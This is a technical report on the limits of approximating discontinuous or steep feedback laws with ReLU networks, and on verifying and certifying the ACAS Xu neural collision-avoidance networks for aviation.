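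A more elementary argument works for a vehicle that moves forward at constant speed and can only steer sideways (own proof). Suppose the starting positions lie side by side, and the outermost ones can pass the obstacle only on their own side. If a ReLU network steers the vehicle, the vehicle's sideways position at the obstacle changes continuously with its starting position. That position is left of the obstacle for one start and right of it for another, so the vehicle hits the obstacle from some start in between. The same is true if the controller holds its commands between samples. Since part of the starting set is unsafe, no reachability tool can prove the whole set safe.

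The set of unsafe starting positions can be tiny. In an example constructed for this report, the sideways speed is ten times the offset from the midline, clipped to ±1, and the obstacle is one second ahead and extends 0.5 to each side. Only starting positions within 0.00025 of the midline then lead to a crash. Random tests over a starting range of width 3 would find a crash about once in 6,000 tries.

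Sensor noise makes the problem much worse, both for laws that jump and for continuous ones. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained controllers by reinforcement learning and added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the measured position. In their obstacle task, the vehicle passed safely when it started 0.15 to either side of the midline, but crashed when it started on the midline. Whenever it had moved slightly to one side, the noise could make it appear to be on the other, and the controller steered it back. In a second task, a point that had to move round a circle to a target got stuck opposite the target for the same reason. These are single simulated runs, but de Priester and colleagues point out that arbitrarily small noise can have this effect.

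Whether a continuous law exists also depends on the starting set. If every starting state leaves enough time to pass on the left, a law that always passes on the left can be continuous, although it gives some vehicles a longer route than passing on the right would.

### Plants that no continuous law can stabilise

An empty space can pose the same difficulty if the plant can't move in every direction. Sontag's example is a shopping cart that rolls along its heading θ and turns, but never slides sideways:

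ẋ₁ = u₁ cos θ, ẋ₂ = u₁ sin θ, θ̇ = u₂.

The cart can reach any position by turning, driving and turning again. But no continuous feedback law can stabilise it, because it fails a necessary condition given by Brockett's theorem. The condition is that, from states near the target, the plant can produce every sufficiently small velocity, in every direction. When its heading is within 90 degrees of zero, the cart cannot move purely sideways, because ẋ₁ = 0 requires u₁ = 0, which makes ẋ₂ zero too.

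The need for such a condition is easiest to see with sampled commands (own proof). Suppose a continuous law moves every state of a small, closed convex region into the interior of that region within one sampling period. If we shift every end state sideways by the same tiny amount, it still lies in the region. The motion followed by the shift is therefore a continuous map of the region into itself, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves some state where it was. From that state, the cart's motion must exactly cancel the shift, so the cart moves sideways with no net turn. This is impossible with constant drive and steering commands, because a cart that doesn't turn rolls straight along its heading.

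By the same argument, no ReLU network, however steep, can achieve even the weaker goal of moving the cart further into a small convex region around the target at every step.

Brockett's condition rules out a continuous stabilising law for many other vehicles and mechanisms. The condition fails for every plant that stands still without commands and has fewer commands than states, provided the commands act in independent directions at the target. If the directions are not independent, a continuous law can exist. For example, u = −(x₁² + x₂²) stabilises the plant ẋ₁ = x₁u, ẋ₂ = x₂u, which has two states and one command.

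### Continuous laws with infinite slope

A stabilising law can be continuous and still have no Lipschitz constant, like the square root near zero. For the plant ẋ = x + u³, the law u = −∛(2x) gives ẋ = −x, which converges to zero. Sontag shows that no law differentiable at the origin can stabilise this plant, because u³ would then be far smaller than x near zero. The same estimate rules out Lipschitz laws. If a network with slope K outputs zero at the origin, the state moves away from zero whenever |x| is below K^(−3/2), or 0.001 for K = 100 (own calculation).

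Here a steep network is a reasonable substitute because it can hold the state close to the target, and a steeper one can hold it closer. The uniform error can also be made arbitrarily small. With a slope limit of K = 100, the smallest possible error near zero is 0.054, and this error falls as 1/√K (own calculation). The approximation theorem of Shen, Yang and Zhang covers such laws because it requires only a modulus of continuity.

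### Nonlinear MPC

Nonlinear MPC can produce both jumps and infinite slopes. Consider a heater that warms a room by u² for an electric current u, when the room is d degrees too cold (own example). A one-step controller minimises

(d − u²)² + 0.2u².

For d above 0.1, the currents √(d − 0.1) and −√(d − 0.1) are both optimal. A solver may return either, and the sign can change from state to state. If the training data contain a mixture of both, a network trained to minimise the average squared error learns to output a current near zero, and the heater stays off.

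Alsmeier and colleagues avoid this by fixing one solution branch, a consistent choice of solution as the state changes, which need not be the global optimum. For the heater, the branch with positive current is continuous, but its slope is infinite at d = 0.1, where the two solutions merge and the cost has no curvature in u. A branch also may not cover all states. With an obstacle, plans that pass on the left form one branch and plans that pass on the right form another, and from some starting states only one side is possible.

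### Safety filters

A safety filter changes an existing controller's command as little as possible to keep the plant safe. Under the changed command, a barrier function h, non-negative on the safe states, must never fall faster than a rate that shrinks to zero at the edge of the safe set. If the command enters the plant's equations linearly, finding the smallest change is a quadratic program.

*Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) proves that the filter is locally Lipschitz, meaning Lipschitz in a neighbourhood of every state, if the command can influence h everywhere. That result uses only the barrier constraint. Once limits on the command are added, *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) does not guarantee Lipschitz continuity. Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés (2023) also point out in *Continuity and Boundedness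 of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* that the command cannot influence h everywhere on a bounded safe set. Somewhere inside the set h has a maximum, where its gradient is zero and no command affects it.

They prove that a weaker condition is enough, namely that the plant is already moving strictly inwards at every edge state where the command has no influence on h. The cart from the minimum-time example fails this condition if its position and speed must stay in the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. Near the state (1, 0), the smallest safe command is 0 along the line of zero speed and about −1 along the edge of the disc where the speed is positive. By the J/2 argument, a network that imitates the filter must be off by at least 0.5 there.

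Here too, a better law is available. The law u = −x₁ − x₂ has slope 1.4, keeps every state in the disc and brings the cart to rest at the centre (own calculation). Alyaseen and colleagues also show that the possible jump points depend only on the safe set, so choosing another h for the same disc can't remove them. Replacing the disc with the tilted ellipse x₁² + x₁x₂ + x₂² ≤ 1 does remove them. The cart then moves inwards at the critical edge states, and the filter is locally Lipschitz (own calculation).

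If the force on the cart is multiplied by x₂², however, the smallest safe command grows without limit near (1, 0). At a speed of 0.1 on the edge of the disc, it is already about −100. Because the filter already uses the smallest safe command, no bounded law, and therefore no continuous one, keeps every state of this disc safe.

### Smooth data and an unbounded slope

A filter can have no Lipschitz constant even when its quadratic program appears well behaved. Mestres, Allibhoy and Cortés (2023), in *Regularity Properties of Optimization-Based Controllers*, work through a counterexample by Robinson with two states and four commands. The cost is half the squared length of the command, the constraints depend smoothly on the state, and at every state some command strictly satisfies all constraints (Slater's condition). Safety filters typically have these same properties.

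Along the line x₁ = s, with s > 0, the fourth command rises from zero at x₂ = 0 to s/2 at x₂ = s²/2. Its average slope over this interval is 1/s, which is 100 at s = 0.01 and grows without limit as s approaches zero. The command is small where it is steep, so limiting the slope of an approximation adds little error. A slope limit of 100 forces an error of only about 0.0006 there (own calculation).

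A more serious effect is that the closed loop can have more than one trajectory from the same starting point. Mestres and colleagues use this fourth command to drive the plant ẋ₁ = 1/2, ẋ₂ = u₄. Starting from the origin, both x₂ = 0 for all time and x₂ = t²/8 satisfy the equations, so after four seconds x₂ could be 0 or 2. The standard safety proof for barrier functions requires a unique trajectory, so it doesn't apply here. Replacing the filter with a ReLU network restores uniqueness, but the network's small approximation errors can determine which of the two paths the plant roughly follows (own remark).

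Mestres and colleagues also trace a confusion in the literature to two meanings of "Lipschitz". The definition in some textbooks compares the command at one fixed state with the commands at nearby states, and Robinson's law satisfies it at every state. The bounds used for network size and sample coverage rely on a definition that compares the commands at any two nearby states, which Robinson's law does not satisfy.

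For a plant with a single command, quadratic programs that satisfy Slater's condition give locally Lipschitz laws. Without the condition, the law can jump even when there is only one state and one command. For example, minimising u²/2 − 2u subject to xu ≤ 0 gives u = 2 for x ≤ 0 and u = 0 for x > 0. Slater's condition fails at x = 0 because the constraint becomes 0 ≤ 0, which no command satisfies strictly.

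### A slope that is finite but huge

Relaxing the last constraint to xu ≤ 0.001 restores Slater's condition, and the law becomes Lipschitz. For positive x, the command is now the smaller of 2 and 0.001/x, and its steepest slope is 4,000 (own example). The theorems then apply, but they show only that a Lipschitz constant exists, and a designer needs its value.

As with the pendulum's balancing torque, that value can greatly overstate the number of pieces needed. For an error of 0.05 on the states from −1 to 1, interpolation based on the slope bound takes 80,000 equal pieces, but six well-placed ones are enough (own calculation). If the feedback law has a jump, however, adding pieces doesn't help.

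### Ways around a jump

The simplest remedy is to imitate a smoother law and accept some loss of performance, such as the cart's extra 1.7 seconds. *Safety-Critical Control with Guaranteed Lipschitz Continuity via Filtered Control Barrier Functions* (2025) instead smooths the command over time by passing it through an auxiliary dynamical system, and proves that the command changes at a bounded rate and stays within its limits. The proof assumes that a Lipschitz input to the auxiliary system exists. A bound on change over time also differs from a bound over states, because the command now depends on the auxiliary system's state too (own remark).

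Other remedies adjust the quadratic program. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) proves local Lipschitz continuity if the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent. It also discusses slack variables, which allow small constraint violations, but warns that using them can void the safety guarantee.

If the task requires choosing between left and right, the controller can store its choice. De Priester and colleagues divide the state space into two overlapping regions and train a separate controller for each. The active controller stays active until the state leaves its region, so noise smaller than the overlap can't make the vehicle switch back and forth. Each controller can be continuous on its own region, so a slope bound is meaningful again (own remark). A proof must then also cover the switching. *Data-Assisted Vision-Based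 Hybrid Control for Robust Stabilization with Obstacle Avoidance* (2022) calls robustness guarantees for such hybrid controllers far from trivial.

Letting a feedback law depend on time as well as state can serve the same purpose as giving it memory. According to Sontag, Coron proved that continuous laws of this kind can stabilise a broad class of plants without drift, in any dimension. A network implementing such a law would need time as an additional input.

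Alsmeier and colleagues keep a single network and require regularity only at the states that the closed loop visits. With probability 1, none of these states lies on a jump. But a continuous network is wrong throughout a strip around the jump, and the plant can land in that strip. If samples cover both sides, a network that meets the scheme's limits on slope and sample error can follow jumps of at most 2ε, where ε is the permitted error (own proof). For their reactor this is 0.1. A larger jump makes the training step fail, so the designer notices the problem, but denser sampling doesn't fix it.

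Verifying the network's closed loop directly avoids comparing the network with a feedback law. A network that replaces the minimum-time jump with a ramp has an error of 1, but a reachability or Lyapunov proof can still succeed, because it only has to show that the cart stops at or near the target. With the obstacle, a proof can cover only starting points outside the sliver around the midline, and something else must keep the vehicle from starting in the sliver. For the shopping cart, no proof of convergence can succeed under a continuous network. Brockett's condition involves only the plant's equations, so a designer can check it before training a network.

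## Aircraft collision avoidance and the certification of learned controllers

ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, can only command an aircraft to turn left, turn right or carry on. Its control law cannot be continuous, because the command has to jump from one option to another at some point. Its designers compute its decisions in advance and store them in a very large table. Researchers have trained neural networks to replace this table, and these networks have become one of the most popular test cases for neural network verification.

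### From a table of scores to 45 networks

Every second, ACAS Xu gives the aircraft carrying it (the ownship) one of five advisories: clear of conflict, or a turn to the left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second. The choice depends on seven variables: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its bearing, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. A lookup table contains a score for each advisory at every point of a grid over these variables, and the system issues the advisory with the best score at the nearest grid point.

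Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) report in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* that the original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Removing grid points where the scores vary smoothly reduced it to 120 million points and just over 2 GB, but older certified hardware requires less than about 120 MB. A single 2.4 MB network gave a different advisory from the table at 2.02 per cent of the grid points, or about 2.4 million points (own calculation).

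That network took 50 times as long to evaluate as the table, so Julian and colleagues split the task among 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time until vertical separation is lost and five previous advisories. Their networks have six hidden layers of 45 units each, while the networks others have since verified have 50 units per layer.

The best two scores are often close together, so a small error can reverse their order. Networks trained on the ordinary squared error reproduced the table's turn advisories only 72 to 74 per cent of the time. Julian and colleagues increased this to between 90 and 94 per cent by penalising an error more heavily if it lowered the best score or raised one of the others.

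The scores also jump. After a turn advisory, the table subtracts a penalty from the clear-of-conflict score if flying straight would bring the aircraft within 4,000 feet of each other. At long range, the score drops from about zero to −15 or lower at the edge of this region, so a continuous network must be off by at least about 7.5 on one side of that edge (own calculation). Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it back to the network's output with a formula. This method works for any jump whose position and size the designer can calculate.

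They then simulated 10 million encounters with sensor noise to estimate the probability of a near mid-air collision, meaning less than 500 feet of horizontal distance without vertical separation. The probability was 1.472 × 10⁻⁴ with the table and 1.451 × 10⁻⁴ with the final networks. The difference is about 20 near collisions, which could easily be chance (own calculation). The first set of 45 networks, trained before they removed the penalty, did worse than the table, at 1.846 × 10⁻⁴.

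### What a score error means for the advisory

Each network is continuous, but the advisory changes abruptly where two scores tie for best. Away from these ties, bounds on the scores still give guarantees about the advisory (own proof). If every network score is within ε of the table's and the table's best score leads by more than 2ε, the network and the table choose the same advisory. If no score has a slope above K, the network's advisory also stays the same within a distance g/(2K) of any state where its best score leads by g, but this distance is zero at a tie.

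### Properties of single networks

*Reluplex* (2017) introduced one of the first verifiers for ReLU networks and used it to check ten properties of the 45 networks.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| With a distant, much slower intruder, the clear-of-conflict score is better than a fixed threshold | 45 | 41 proofs, 4 timeouts |
| In similar situations, clear of conflict is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proof, 35 counterexamples |
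| With an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never clear of conflict (two properties) | 42 each | all proofs |
| The advisory is consistent within a particular region (six properties) | 1 each | 4 proofs, 1 counterexample, 1 timeout |

The 35 counterexamples were acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory. The one in the last row was an error. After a weak left turn and with large vertical separation, the network should only continue that turn or give "clear of conflict", but for some inputs it gave another advisory, which contradicted the table.

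The 41 proofs in the first row took 2.7 hours each on average (own calculation). The organisers of the 2026 verification competition allowed about two minutes per problem on these networks.

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call such properties sanity checks. A network can correctly advise a turn when an intruder is ahead, but its later advisories can still cause a collision.

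### Whole encounters

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that no encounter ends in a near collision. They assumed perfect sensors, immediate compliance with every advisory, constant speeds and an intruder that flies straight. Their method rounds the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings to a grid before the network runs, so the network can receive only finitely many inputs.

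The search runs backwards from all collision states, which it divides into 1,267,200 groups. For each group, it computes which states could have led there one second earlier, runs the networks on the rounded versions of these states, and keeps those where the advisory matches. It repeats this until no earlier states remain or it reaches the start of an encounter, with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart.

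Within a minute, the search found encounters that end in a near collision, and they end the same way with the original networks, without rounding. In one, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back into the path. In another, the ownship was slow and the turn advisory came as soon as the intruder was in range, but they still collided. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this case, but the existing range is long enough, and the sequence of advisories is at fault. Even at the minimum speed of 100 feet per second, the ownship has 46 seconds before the fastest intruder arrives, and a strong turn through 90 degrees to the better side would take it well over 1,000 feet off the intruder's line (own calculation).

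A third encounter involved the intruder's bearing, which switches from −180 to 180 degrees directly behind the ownship. These values represent the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision. A slope bound on the network would not prevent such a change, because the two inputs are far apart. Using the sine and cosine of the bearing as inputs would remove the jump (own remark).

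Random simulation found far fewer of these cases. For aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 near collisions on average. When the vertical separation shrank during the encounter, the average was 0.07, or about one near collision in 21 million encounters (own calculation). In 150 million simulations at the same altitude, the ownship's speed in a near collision never exceeded 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a near collision at 882 feet per second.

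Bak and Tran proved safety for ownship speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, which took 32 minutes. The proof applies to the controller with rounded inputs, so an aircraft would have to round them in the same way. It also checks for collisions only once per second, but two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot collision zone in 0.42 seconds (own calculation). Bak and Tran say their method can be extended to continuous time.

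These results are for research networks trained on an early version of the table, not a system in service. Bak and Tran don't report how the table handles the same encounters, so some of the collisions might have happened with it too.

Other closed-loop studies had better results under narrower conditions. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) covers the five networks for aircraft at the same altitude and guarantees safety in every scenario it proposes. Those scenarios start from limited sets of positions, so the guarantees are consistent with the collisions.

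Julian and Kochenderfer built two open-source systems modelled on the ACAS X family, one for turns and one for climbs and descents, and proved both safe within stated limits on how the aircraft manoeuvre. Unlike Bak and Tran, they let the intruder turn, by up to 1 degree per second, but in the turning system they fixed the aircraft speeds at 200 and 185 feet per second. Bak and Tran report that analysing the turning system took 227 hours of processor time. With the same fixed speeds and an intruder that flies straight, Bak and Tran's method proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute.

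For the vertical system, nine networks totalling 103 kB gave the correct advisory 94.9 per cent of the time. The full table of scores takes up 1.22 GB, but it covers 39 climb and descent rates of the intruder, whereas the networks assume that the intruder flies level. The networks are about 12,000 times smaller than the full table, but only about 320 times smaller than the part they replace (own calculation).

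### Keeping part of the table as a fallback

Another option is to replace the table with a network only where the two provably agree. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, by Damour and colleagues (2021), uses the table as the specification and divides the state space into boxes with table points at their corners. A verifier determines which advisories the network can give anywhere in a box. The box passes if the table gives each of those advisories at one or more of the box's corners.

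In flight, a separate module finds the box that contains the current state. The system uses the network if that box passed the test, and a stored extract of the table otherwise. The test allows for jumps, because the network may switch advisories anywhere in a box whose corners have different ones. The test also needs no slope bound. Damour and colleagues point out that the scores' derivatives are not similarly bounded everywhere, since some scores rise quickly from 0 to 15,000 at distances below 5,000 feet.

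Pagetti (2023), in *CertifAI*, reports what share of boxes passed for each of four sets of networks. There are 304,000 boxes when both speeds are fixed and about 36.8 million when the speeds vary.

| Networks, as labelled by Pagetti | Passed, fixed speeds | Time | Passed, variable speeds | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex NN | 84% | 5 days | – | over a year |
| Adversarial | 94% | 17 hours | 93.4% | 29 days |
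| Corner | 90% | 32 hours | – | over a month |
| deellip | 92% | 26 minutes | 92.9% | 3 days |

The system therefore needs the table in 6 to 16 per cent of boxes with fixed speeds and in about 7 per cent with variable speeds. These percentages do not measure how much of the flying time requires the table. Damour and colleagues found the difficult boxes mainly where the system orders a turn, where a wrong advisory also matters most.

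The last label is also the name of a software library for networks with a built-in slope limit. If Pagetti's group used that library, the slope limit made verification about ten times faster in the variable-speed case and lowered the share of boxes that passed by only half a percentage point (own reading).

The memory needed for the failed boxes depends on how the system stores them. With variable speeds, the best networks leave 2.4 million failed boxes. Storing two opposite corners of each, as Damour and colleagues do with fixed speeds, would take about 97 MB, most of the 120 MB that Julian and colleagues considered acceptable. Storing one bit for every box to show whether it passed, plus one permitted advisory for each failed box, would take less than 6 MB (own calculation).

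This design issues only advisories that the table gives at a corner of the current box. The proof does not show that the table prevents collisions, and in simulations by Julian and colleagues the table did not always prevent them. Damour and colleagues rely on the fact that the authorities have accepted the tables as a standard. EUROCAE, which develops European standards for aviation electronics, published the algorithms of ACAS Xu in *ED-275 Vol. II* (2020).

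### What aviation guidance asks of a learned component

Certification requires evidence that an aircraft system complies with regulations. For software, Pagetti lists code that engineers can trace back to requirements, a tight bound on its running time, and intense testing. Engineers can't trace an individual trained weight to its own requirement, so the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing an additional approach called learning assurance. This work began with a 2020 joint report with the company Daedalean, and a second joint report followed.

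EASA's AI Concept Paper includes objectives for the stability of both the learning algorithm and the trained model. A learning algorithm is stable if small changes in the training data lead to similar networks, and a trained model is stable if small changes in its input cause small changes in its output. In the ForMuLA project, EASA and Collins Aerospace examined how formal methods could help meet these objectives, and the project's report appeared in April 2023. Cofer (2023) describes its worked example, which estimates the remaining useful life of equipment and is not a controller.

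A later EASA project, MLEAP, studied whether training data are representative, what guarantees exist that models will generalise, and how robust models are. EASA used the project's first findings in Issue 2 of the Concept Paper and intends the final report to support its rulemaking on AI.

A generalisation bound limits how much worse a network's average error can be on new data than on its training data. Like the statistical tests of learned MPC controllers, it allows large errors at individual states. Its role in ACAS Xu is unusual because the complete specification is available for training. Damour and colleagues trained and tested on the whole table and welcomed overfitting. This leaves open how the network behaves between the grid points, which the proofs for individual boxes settle directly.

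SAE and EUROCAE, the American and European standards bodies, are writing a joint standard on machine learning, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) applied a draft of the standard to ACAS Xu. They built an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about a system to evidence. They warned that the case might have to change because the working group had not yet released anything.

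In *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, Werner (2025) described EASA's guidelines as still under development in January 2025. Both the guidelines and the joint standard may have advanced by 2026, so a designer has to check with EASA and the standards bodies which version applies.

Neither EASA's announcements nor Gabreau and colleagues' abstract mentions Lipschitz constants, though the announcements do mention stability, generalisation and robustness. These summaries are too short to show whether the full texts require a Lipschitz constant or a justification of one.

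A developer can demonstrate stability without a Lipschitz constant. MathWorks, a software company, does so for the ACAS Xu networks by computing a range that contains each output over a box of inputs. The output can't change by more than the width of that range within the box. *Reluplex* instead checks whether the advisory changes. At one test point, it proves that changing every input by up to 0.025 in the network's units never changes the advisory, but changes of up to 0.05 can.

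If a developer does submit a Lipschitz constant, how it was obtained matters as much as its value. A constant computed from the network's weights is a proven bound, but one estimated from samples has the same weakness as the constant in the reactor certificate (own remark).

A bound on running time is easier to obtain. Pagetti reports a bound of 6.1 million processor cycles for one evaluation of an ACAS Xu network, with code from a generator that her group developed. The bound for another generator's code for the same network was 36.8 million cycles, because the analysis had to assume that every call to a layer function ran the slowest layer of its type.

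Flight tests on NASA's unmanned aircraft Ikhana used the table in 2014, according to Julian and colleagues. Wu, Barrett and colleagues write that researchers are exploring networks for small aircraft with limited storage. None of the studies described here reports a flight with the networks in control.
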